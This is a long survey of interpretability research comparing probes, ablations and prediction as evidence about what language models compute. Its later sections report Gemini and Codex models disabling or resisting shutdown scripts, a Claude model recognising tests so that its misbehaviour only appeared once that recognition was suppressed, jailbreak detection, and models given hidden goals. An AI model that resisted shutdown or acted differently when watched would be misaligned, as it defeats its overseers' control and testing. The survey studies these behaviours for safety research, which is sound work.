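The counting rule accepts a string of parentheses if it has as many opening as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", whose third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, and all 270 models were at least 99% accurate on strings like these. On 1,000 new strings on which the rules disagree, some models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly all of them, as the nesting rule requires.

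Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's choice from its attention on familiar strings. They looked at how strongly each head attended to each position when the model reached the end of the string. A position is a violation if there have been more closing than opening parentheses up to that point, like the third position in "())(". They called a head hierarchical if a single threshold separated its attention to violations from its attention to other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

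They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. The test missed about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule, which evidently did so without a detectable head. On models kept aside for testing, the AUROC was 0.85. This result is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' rating of attention analysis as failing their standard of predictability, though only in very small networks.

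### When ablation improves the behaviour a head predicts

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions otherwise. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, which suggests that both help models follow it.

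To check, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less closely on new strings, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more closely, so the sign-matching heads had apparently been interfering with the rule. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

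The reversal holds only for heads that Li and colleagues classified by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. Heads classified on new strings also predict the nesting rule well, so the study still shows that predicting a behaviour is different from causing it. But it does not show that the heads used for the successful prediction suppress the behaviour they predicted.

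The ablations also bear on the second team's result at layer 8. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects across models was only 0.24, partly because the effects on familiar strings hardly varied. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data, much like the self-repair described earlier, and become unreliable on new data. If that holds for language models, the second team should repeat its ablation on unusual sentences before concluding that the model does not use number at layer 8.

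A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one both work here, because they are the same word. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

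Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% used the grammatical rule on new sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that used it. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models used the rule. Predicting that every model would use it would therefore have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the test based on heads, so the heads improved prediction only modestly. Ablating them changed use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average, which means they neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the parenthesis models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

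### One model or a population of models

Huang and colleagues found that causal features make the best predictors, and Li and colleagues found that a feature can predict well without causing the behaviour. Both can be right because they predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers would be correct. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a useful predictor has to change when the computation goes wrong on a particular prompt. A variable that the answer depends on is a natural candidate. Other variables may correlate with it on familiar prompts but stop doing so when the prompts change.

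The second study is about which of many models learned a given rule. Training determines both a model's rule and its attention patterns, so if learning the nesting rule tends to produce certain heads, those heads will indicate that a model learned the rule even if they play no part in applying it. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be such a side effect of training, or that they may malfunction on new data. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance, though no one supposes that the hair causes the tolerance.

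A prediction across models can use causal evidence too. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by comparing the circuits they use for each class of object. With $S_{ij}$ as the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one visual style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and $c$ as the number of classes, the score is

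$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

The score is high when a model uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in a photograph and a dog in a sketch, and different circuits for different classes. The ranking of models by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between activations. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows. The proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they checked on their own classifiers but did not derive.

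A researcher with one large language model may be unable to use either approach. Counterfactual simulation needs a known algorithm, a subspace that holds one of its variables, and a set of prompts on which the model follows the algorithm. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier studies, but no algorithm is known for a task like giving medical advice. The population approach needs dozens of models that learned the same task and turned out differently. One large model is a single data point, and an association found in three-layer transformers may not hold for it. Checkpoints from a single training run would add data points, but they share most of their training history, so they would provide much less evidence than independent models.

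### How a predictive test can mislead

A predictor may succeed because it tracks something other than the proposed mechanism. In the parenthesis experiment, a formula that used only a model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for hierarchical heads, even though those settings do not explain how a model checks parentheses. When Li and colleagues tested on combinations of depth and weight decay that the formula had not seen, its AUROC fell to 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73. Exposing a correlate requires cases in which it and the proposed mechanism predict different results, and someone has to have thought of the correlate to choose those cases.

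A comparison with simpler evidence can also show that the internal evidence adds nothing. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompts. Other agents then tried to predict the edits' effects. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. An explanation based on activations could therefore score well on such a test because of information that was already in the transcript.

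Two explanations may also make the same, or nearly the same, predictions. If they disagree on only 20 of 1,000 new prompts, their overall accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points, and only those 20 prompts help show which is better, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with explanations based on the geometry of activations, where two different geometric changes can account for the same failure. If two explanations agree on every input anyone can construct, only an intervention can distinguish them.

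The choice of new inputs can favour one side even when the researcher has no such intention. Huang and colleagues selected changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. They had a good reason, since a model that makes no errors leaves nothing to predict, but the choice affects the comparison. In one series on the city task, they gave the model two example cities from the same country before asking about a third city elsewhere:

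| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence score | AUROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The methods perform equally well on examples from Vietnam, but counterfactual simulation performs far better on examples from Suriname. The average advantage of 13.84% therefore depends partly on how severe the chosen changes were. A researcher who picks the inputs after seeing such results could produce almost any gap between zero and 0.19.

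Letting someone else fix the test in advance removes that freedom. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition on olympiad mathematics that works this way. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The 30 test problems stay hidden on the organisers' servers. In a trial with an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe predicted correctly 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers plan to leave out problems on which a change has no consistent effect, so the scores will cover only clear cases.

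## A worked case in which a truth probe and ablation disagree

In September 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality* reported two results about truth that seem to conflict. The language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to lie when labeling statements "True" or "False". A probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but ablating the 16 dictionary features that align best with the probe's weights changed the model's answer on only 6% of statements. A reader could conclude from the probe that the model uses the truth signal, or from the ablation that it doesn't.

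### The truth probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, designed the probe to correct a known failure. Earlier probes, trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", did not work on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler approximate the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

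where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, so part of it has the wrong sign on negated statements.

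Least squares gives both directions. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, $t_G$ is half the difference between the average true activation and the average false one, after subtracting each dataset's average. This makes it a mean difference, which is the kind of direction that steered better than probe weights in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison. Bürger and colleagues' full method adds a direction for polarity and a final classifier. It reached about 94% accuracy on unseen topics, and also on lies and truthful replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play. Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work.

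The instruction to lie comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which compared honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the dishonest prompt lowered accuracy from 98% to 16% on affirmative statements, but only from 96% to 44% on negated ones, so the model did not always obey. *Decodability is Not Causality* used only the dishonest prompt and fitted $t_G$ at layer 20, at the last token before the answer, whereas Bürger and colleagues had used the last token of the statement.

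### Two rankings of the same features

The sparse autoencoder for layer 20 has 16,384 dictionary features. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and $w$ is the probe's direction, the probe's reading is roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and again by gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change if the feature's strength changed slightly. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Chance would produce less than one match in the top 100, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

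Neither ranking accounts for how strongly a feature fires. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1, and another has an alignment of 0.3 and a typical strength of 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading and the second contributes 1.5, yet the alignment ranking puts the first one higher. The researchers therefore made a third selection using an activation-aware mask, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to reproduce the probe's reading with as few features as possible. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features were also in the alignment ranking's top 16.

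### What the ablations changed

To ablate a set of features, the researchers subtracted each feature's contribution, $f_i d_i$, from the activation and let the model continue. They compared shared features, which rank highly in both lists, with equal numbers of probe-only features and random ones. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones.

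The next table gives averages over five samples of 600 statements, with 16 features in each set. The last column is the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

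In a separate comparison, projecting out the whole direction $t_G$ flipped 18.1%.

The researchers also checked coherence by measuring the share of outputs that were still either "True" or "False". It stayed at 100%, so the flips are not garbled text. The check would miss other damage, since a model that answered "False" to everything would also score 100%.

### Whether the claims conflict

The probe's AUROC shows that truth is decodable at layer 20. The 6% result shows that the best-aligned features together have little influence on the answer, and the 18.1% result shows that the direction as a whole has more. These three results can all be correct. The study's evidence indicates that the model does respond to the probe's direction, although the title suggests a split between what a probe can read and what a model uses. The study makes the narrower claim that the geometry of the weights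 is a poor guide to which dictionary features carry that influence.

That claim also depends on the choice of probe. A logistic regression probe had a training accuracy of at least 98% at every strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) the researchers tried. Yet its 30 most heavily weighted features changed so much that two settings had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared features divided by all features in either list). Similarly accurate probes can therefore rely on different features. The researchers sensibly chose $t_G$ because it has no regularisation setting, but their result is about $t_G$, not truth probes in general.

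Ablating dictionary features also can't test anything the dictionary leaves out. The researchers found this with a second probe, which detects programs that hard-code the answers to their tests. The dictionary preserved only 26% of that probe's signal, and ablating the relevant features barely affected the probe's predictions on the original activations. For the truth probe, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstructed and original activations, but not how much of the probe's signal the dictionary preserved.

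### Noise and controls

Across five resamples of the data, ablating 23 shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, and ablating the same number of probe-only features flipped 5.9%. For the held-out split, the researchers fitted the probe and both rankings on 800 of the 1,600 statements and ran the ablations on the other 800. Ablating 28 shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. Treating the two rates as independent, the difference of 3.7 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.0 points.

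Shared features therefore still flip more answers, but 1.4 to 2 times as many in these comparisons, rather than the four times implied by 27% and 6%. The 27% also depends on how many shared features are included. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed answers the other way.

Both halves of the split draw from the same twelve sets of statements, so the test covers new statements but not new kinds of statement. Removing 16 shared features flipped an average of 8.1% of answers when every set counted equally, but it flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none in two other sets.

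The random control is weaker than it looks, because most dictionary features are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing. The best-aligned features partly control for the size of the removal. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but flipped fewer answers, so general damage is unlikely to explain the shared set's larger effect. The 18.1% for the whole direction has no such control.

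Counting flips can also understate an ablation's effect. In one sample of 800 statements, the unaltered model answered "True" 710 times. An ablation that pushed every answer towards "True" could flip at most the other 90, or 11%, however strong it was. The researchers report the direction of the flips only for the shared set, where 86 of 90 went from "True" to "False". The 6% figure may understate the influence of the probe-only features if ablating some of them pushes answers towards "True". Reporting the average change in the model's preference between "True" and "False" for each set would show whether it does.

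### What the ranking rule settles

If we rank interventions above correlations, the ablations are better evidence than the alignment scores about what the model uses. We can't use that ranking to decide between the 6% and the 18.1%, because both come from ablations.

The rule is also limited to evidence of use and doesn't cover ways of finding candidates. The mask found the most influential set of 16 features using only the probe and the activations, with no information about the model's answers. The gradient ranking used the model's response but performed no better than probe alignment. The researchers suggest that the set shared by the two rankings works because its features are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity, and the gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with feature strength. Why the shared set works better than either ranking remains unexplained.

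### Two causal models of the lie

Even if the model uses $t_G$, the direction may not represent truth. A model that obeys an instruction to lie answers "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one. A probe trained under that instruction alone cannot distinguish the truth of the statement from the answer the model is about to give. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results do not show whether one direction represents the same thing when the instruction changes.

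Causal abstraction can test this by comparing two high-level models. In the first, layer 20 stores whether the statement is true, and later layers reverse that value if the instruction demands a lie. In the second, layer 20 already stores the answer. If the language model obeys the dishonest instruction for "The giant anteater is a fish", it answers "True". A researcher then patches the activation by replacing its part along $t_G$ with the corresponding part from another run.

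| Source of the patch | Prediction if layer 20 stores truth | Prediction if layer 20 stores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, dishonest instruction | "False" | "False" |
| True statement, honest instruction | "False" | "True" |
| False statement, honest instruction | "True" | "False" |

Patches between two dishonest runs cannot separate the models, while patches from honest runs can. The researchers ran neither kind.

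The shared features might instead carry a constant preference for the word "True". Removing them lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, so at least 70 of the 86 flips to "False" were on true statements. A truth signal would explain this, but so would a uniform push towards "False", because the instruction to lie already brings true statements closer to that answer. The researchers could test between these explanations by comparing how much the ablation changes the model's preference for "True" over "False" on true statements and on false ones. A constant preference would produce about the same change on both, and the existing runs should be enough to check this.

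### Whether the ablated states are natural

The shared ablation removed little of the activation and changed next-token probabilities only modestly, with an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats (zero would mean no change). But a small intervention can still work through an abnormal route, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

The replacement values may also affect the result. Each feature is often zero on ordinary text, but all 16 may never be zero together on a true statement. Projecting out $t_G$ also removes any constant amount of it shared by true and false statements, which could shift every answer in the same direction. Replacing each value with its average would preserve this constant part. Swapping in feature strengths from another statement and clamping later neurons would test the remaining possibilities.

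### A prediction that would separate the readings

The simplest predictive test, which needs no intervention, is to freeze $t_G$, switch to the honest instruction and read the probe again. True statements should still score higher than false ones if the direction tracks truth, but lower if it tracks the answer the model is about to give.

For a second test, a researcher could find new statements on which the full probe reading and the total contribution of the shared features imply different answers, then check which answer the model gives. Bürger and colleagues built sets of German translations and of statements joined by "and" or "or" that were not used in the September rankings. Either predictor would also have to beat the rule of always predicting "True", which correctly predicted 89% of the unaltered model's answers in the sample of 800.

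### The verdict

| Criterion | Checks the researchers made | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | Ablated the whole direction as well as single features | Measure how much of the truth probe's signal the dictionary preserves |
| Noise and controls | Five resamples, held-out half, random features | Match the amount of activation removed; report changes in preference; try other dictionaries |
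| Ranking rule | Ablated every set of features they ranked | Restore features as well as remove them |
| Causal model | None | Patch between honest and dishonest runs |
| Natural states | Coherence, size of the change, next-token probabilities | Use average or resampled values; clamp later neurons |
| Prediction | New statements from the same twelve sets | New kinds of statement and the honest instruction |

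The evidence covers only layer 20 of this model under this instruction, where alignment with the probe's weights is a poor way to find the dictionary features that influence the answer. The probe's direction itself probably has some influence, but confirming this would take a better control.

The study does not support the stronger conclusion that the probe reads something the model ignores. The probe-only features flipped about six times as many answers as random features did, so the model may use them too. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the shared features to be the model's mechanism for lying, and that nearly all of their causal evidence comes from one model, one layer and one dictionary.

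### A second study of feature scores

The following month, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) supported the central claim in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They proved that scores based only on activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. One of their examples resembles Jiang's network with two copies of a property, in which a probe can read a copy that later layers ignore.

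Their alternative is intervention attribution,

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For an ablation, this multiplies a feature's strength by its gradient. The September gradient ranking left out the strength, which may be why it did so badly.

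Across four models and up to eleven tasks, Guo and colleagues found that gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91 to 97% of single-feature ablations that had one, while probes did so for 17 to 35%. The probes scored below chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probes predicted no change for features that fire only at earlier tokens. That problem does not arise in the September study, where the probe and the ablations used the same token.

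The mask is consistent with the proof. Scores that don't determine an intervention's effect can still pick out influential features in a particular case, and the researchers learned only by ablating its features that the mask had done so. Guo and colleagues did not study truth probes, so their results don't show whether $t_G$ represents truth or the coming answer.

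## Why researchers disagree about which evidence is decisive

Two researchers could accept every number in the truth-probe study and still disagree about which one matters. A researcher who wants to know what the model uses will look at the ablations, while one who wants a lie detector will care more about the AUROC. Published disagreements about which evidence should be decisive also stem from different goals, as well as from unsettled factual questions about networks.

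### Interventions as the deciding evidence

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction rests on the view that only interventions can show how a network reasons. Arora (2023) gives an early, simple argument for this view in *The Hittite problem*. Arora's example is a hypothetical transformer that represents each word with a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else. A flexible enough probe could learn to pick out the nouns by memorising a label for every slot, even if the model treated nouns like any other words.

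Taken to the limit, such a probe measures how much information an activation contains about a property. By that measure, the raw text is the best place to look, because no layer can contain more information about the text than the text itself. Arora concludes that probing shows which information a model could use, when the question is which it does use.

The strongest reply is that interventions rarely isolate their target as well as this argument requires. Li and colleagues compare them to gene editing. Cutting DNA with CRISPR can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unknowingly select cells whose p53 response is faulty and credit the edited gene with an effect that comes from p53. Arora concedes a similar point about networks. A model may represent "no information" by a vector other than zero, so zero ablation can put it in an unfamiliar state, and mean ablation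 can too. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted alignment maps, even a perfect score under intervention can be uninformative.

All of these objections concern particular interventions, so Arora's argument against probes survives them.

### Assumptions before verdicts

Lin and Liu agree that causal questions need causal evidence, but deny that an intervention alone is enough. By "Validation is not identification", they mean that a large effect does not by itself establish a mechanism.

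Some researchers follow economists in stating the assumptions a study depends on. A study of how job training affects wages, for example, has to assume that one person's training doesn't change another's wages. It also has to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who took the training would otherwise have earned about as much as those who didn't. Economists still disagree after stating these assumptions, but critics can see what to test.

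The history of one circuit supports stating assumptions early. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small without stating the assumption that their patches did not open parallel routes. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can open such a route. Lin and Liu suggest that this kind of criticism has made patching researchers more careful. In their audit, two of seven patching papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, while all six papers on sparse autoencoders did. Those counts are small and come from abstracts.

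However, readers cannot choose between two results using only a list of assumptions. Nobody can fully test whether a circuit includes every causal route, so a reader who waits for certainty will never decide. Two papers could both follow Lin and Liu's rule and still disagree. The rule also applies only to causal claims, so it does not cover a claim that a head predicts a behaviour.

### Prediction without a mechanism

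Li and colleagues take that approach and defend it with an old distinction from the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the things a successful theory describes, such as quarks, really exist, while instrumentalists hold that a theory aims to predict what people can observe. For example, someone might predict that a friend will take an umbrella by assuming she believes it will rain, without assuming that any part of her brain is that belief.

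For a realist, "this model checks nesting" is true only if something inside the model does the checking. Li and colleagues call their objective instrumentalist, so they consider the description good enough if it lets a researcher infer how the model will treat new strings. They also appeal to the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it follows, and the machinery that carries out the algorithm. On this view, an ablation tests the machinery, while an attention pattern can be a sign of the algorithm.

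Li and colleagues argue on practical grounds that a user needs to know when a model will fail, much as engineers specify the conditions under which an instrument works. Causal tests on familiar data can miss this. Some of their one-layer parenthesis models accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. The models could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones and the models classified familiar strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the models learned to override only on familiar strings. If they are right, ablating the circuit on those strings would have little effect, but they have not located it.

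A realist can reply that researchers can't tell from a correlation alone when it will stop holding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes a similar point about safety methods. It compares using a method without knowing why it works to changing settings in broken software until the fault disappears. In the parenthesis experiment, the formula based on training settings failed without warning. The attention heads were more reliable, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads may matter less in larger models, and that researchers seldom know which rules to look for outside synthetic tasks.

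### Beating a simple baseline

Other researchers judge a method by whether it does a useful task better than a method that needs fewer resources. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, adopted this test for sparse autoencoders because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features an autoencoder learns. They were not sure that true features exist.

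The researchers wanted to detect prompts from users seeking help to cause harm. Some of these included a jailbreak, wording designed to stop a model from refusing. Other prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They expected dictionary features to help because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

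| What the probe could use | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary feature | Could not fit the training data | Much worse |
| About 20 dictionary features | Good | Clearly worse than the whole activation |

Training the dictionary further on chat text closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts, so the dictionary had probably discarded relevant information.

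The features had one success, which was to reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets. Removing them slightly favoured the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned them. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were able to find such flaws about as well without a dictionary. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also reports that probes on dictionary features did not consistently beat baselines in difficult conditions. After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues made dictionary research a lower priority but kept dictionaries as a tool for exploration.

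The experiment shows which method to use for detecting harmful prompts, but it is weaker evidence about which method describes the model correctly. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the lack of a single one in the dictionary is accurate. The dictionary could therefore describe the model more accurately than the probe and still be worse at detecting harmful prompts. The result also reverses the usual ranking of the methods, but for a reason unrelated to causation, since a linear probe can be an excellent detector even though it is weak evidence of what a model uses.

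### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this test a general policy. The team now asks researchers to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones, and to try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and co-wrote the guide to activation patching cited throughout the earlier sections, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

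In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not examine any activations, and they no longer believe that methods that examine a network's internals are inherently more rigorous. The explanation has limits, since Palisade researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

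A second example does use the model's internals. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A vector made from one pair of prompts did this at least as well as dictionary features. Google DeepMind's team thinks it possible, but unlikely, that the vector also contains concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the misbehaviour that the test measured. Ruling this out requires the kind of check on an intervention that Lin and Liu ask for, so practical tests can still rely on causal assumptions.

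The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that detects only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

### Replies from researchers who want full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared within days of the DeepMind statement and defends the goal of understanding networks completely, mainly by analogy with debugging. A programmer can print a few values and guess the fault from them, or open a debugger and see the program's whole state, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Seeing the whole state matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be hiding its aims.

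The essay also answers the objection that this goal gives researchers no feedback. They can replace a network's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and check whether performance holds up, or apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. The author takes this to mean that the field still has room to improve, and points to signs of progress. The circuit for the two-name task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Researchers at OpenAI have recently explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they trained new, sparser models instead of explaining existing ones, which the author admits makes the comparison harder.

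A commenter replied that the goal is unattainable because being sure of an answer about a network would require accounting for the whole network, to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that overturns the answer. The more modest goal of reliable but unproven answers is complicated by self-repair and by attention heads that work against the correct output. The commenter also doubted that this modest goal differs much from the pragmatic one.

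*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the pragmatic approach for a different reason. It argues that researchers who try to measure both what a study teaches them about a network and how much it improves a chosen score soon measure only the score. Working with activations takes extra work, and the results are then compared with those of simpler methods that don't use them, so research that increases understanding but doesn't win the comparison gets dropped.

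The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection. A proxy task can test understanding when researchers have trained the answer into the model. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group that hasn't been told the goal tries to find it. The team holds studies of such models to a higher standard, because the models' quirks may not appear in ordinary ones.

### Weighing several virtues

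*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both of which looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations by several qualities they take to be signs of truth, which makes their position realist.

An explanation first has to be valid, and they set four conditions. It must:

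- concern the network itself, not the surrounding system, such as the procedure for sampling words from the network's probabilities;
- refer to real entities inside the network;
- trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour;
- make predictions that could turn out false.

The third condition excludes statistical correlations, however accurate. A probe score of 98% is not a valid explanation by this standard, and neither is an attention pattern that only predicts which rule a model follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject explanations that group activations into clusters for the same reason, although such explanations make testable predictions. The account of Gemini's confusion would probably fail too, because it refers only to the prompt and the written reasoning, not to anything inside the network.

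Valid explanations then compete on their virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mathematically. Three matter most for choosing between them. Simplicity can mean a small number of entities, a short description or a short program. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to observations made after someone proposed it, which resembles the predictive tests described earlier. The third is being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ has this virtue if no small edit to it would raise

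$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data used to build the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose the claim that a model reads grammatical number at layer 8 takes 100 bits to state and gives the data a probability of $2^{-20}$. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −120. An exception for some awkward sentences costs 15 bits and raises the probability to $2^{-12}$. The score falls to −127, so the exception isn't worth adding. If the exception had raised the probability to $2^{-2}$, the score would have been −117, and the original claim would not have been hard to vary.

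Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for connecting separate results:

$$CoEx(E) = \log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$$

If an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.4, instead of the 0.25 they would have if independent, it gains $\log_2(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.68$ bits.

By these standards, dictionary features do well on falsifiability but may be too easy to vary, because some active features barely affect the output and so act as free parameters. Circuits are testable and causal, but researchers seldom show how the circuits for different tasks fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound with less computation. Nobody yet knows how to prove useful bounds for much larger models.

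The main difficulty is that the framework doesn't say how much each virtue counts, so two researchers could apply it to the same explanations and choose differently. It also leaves the definition of simplicity as an open problem. Favoring simplicity might even be misleading. The DeepMind team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy heuristics. If so, the simplest explanation may leave out the part that produced a particular answer.

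### One attention head under five standards

The standards give very different verdicts on a sign-matching head in one of Li and colleagues' parenthesis models. The presence of such heads predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, yet flattening their attention makes the model follow it more strongly, at least for heads classified by their attention on new strings. The verdicts in the table come from applying each standard to this case. Among the researchers who hold these standards, only Li and colleagues have discussed it.

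| Standard | Verdict on the head | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention (Geiger and colleagues, Arora) | The head works against the nesting rule | Patches between ordinary runs that show the head supporting the rule |
| Stated assumptions (Lin and Liu) | Suppression is not yet established | A test showing that flattened attention opens no unusual route |
| Prediction (Li and colleagues) | The head is a good sign that the model follows the rule | Failure of the prediction in newly trained models |
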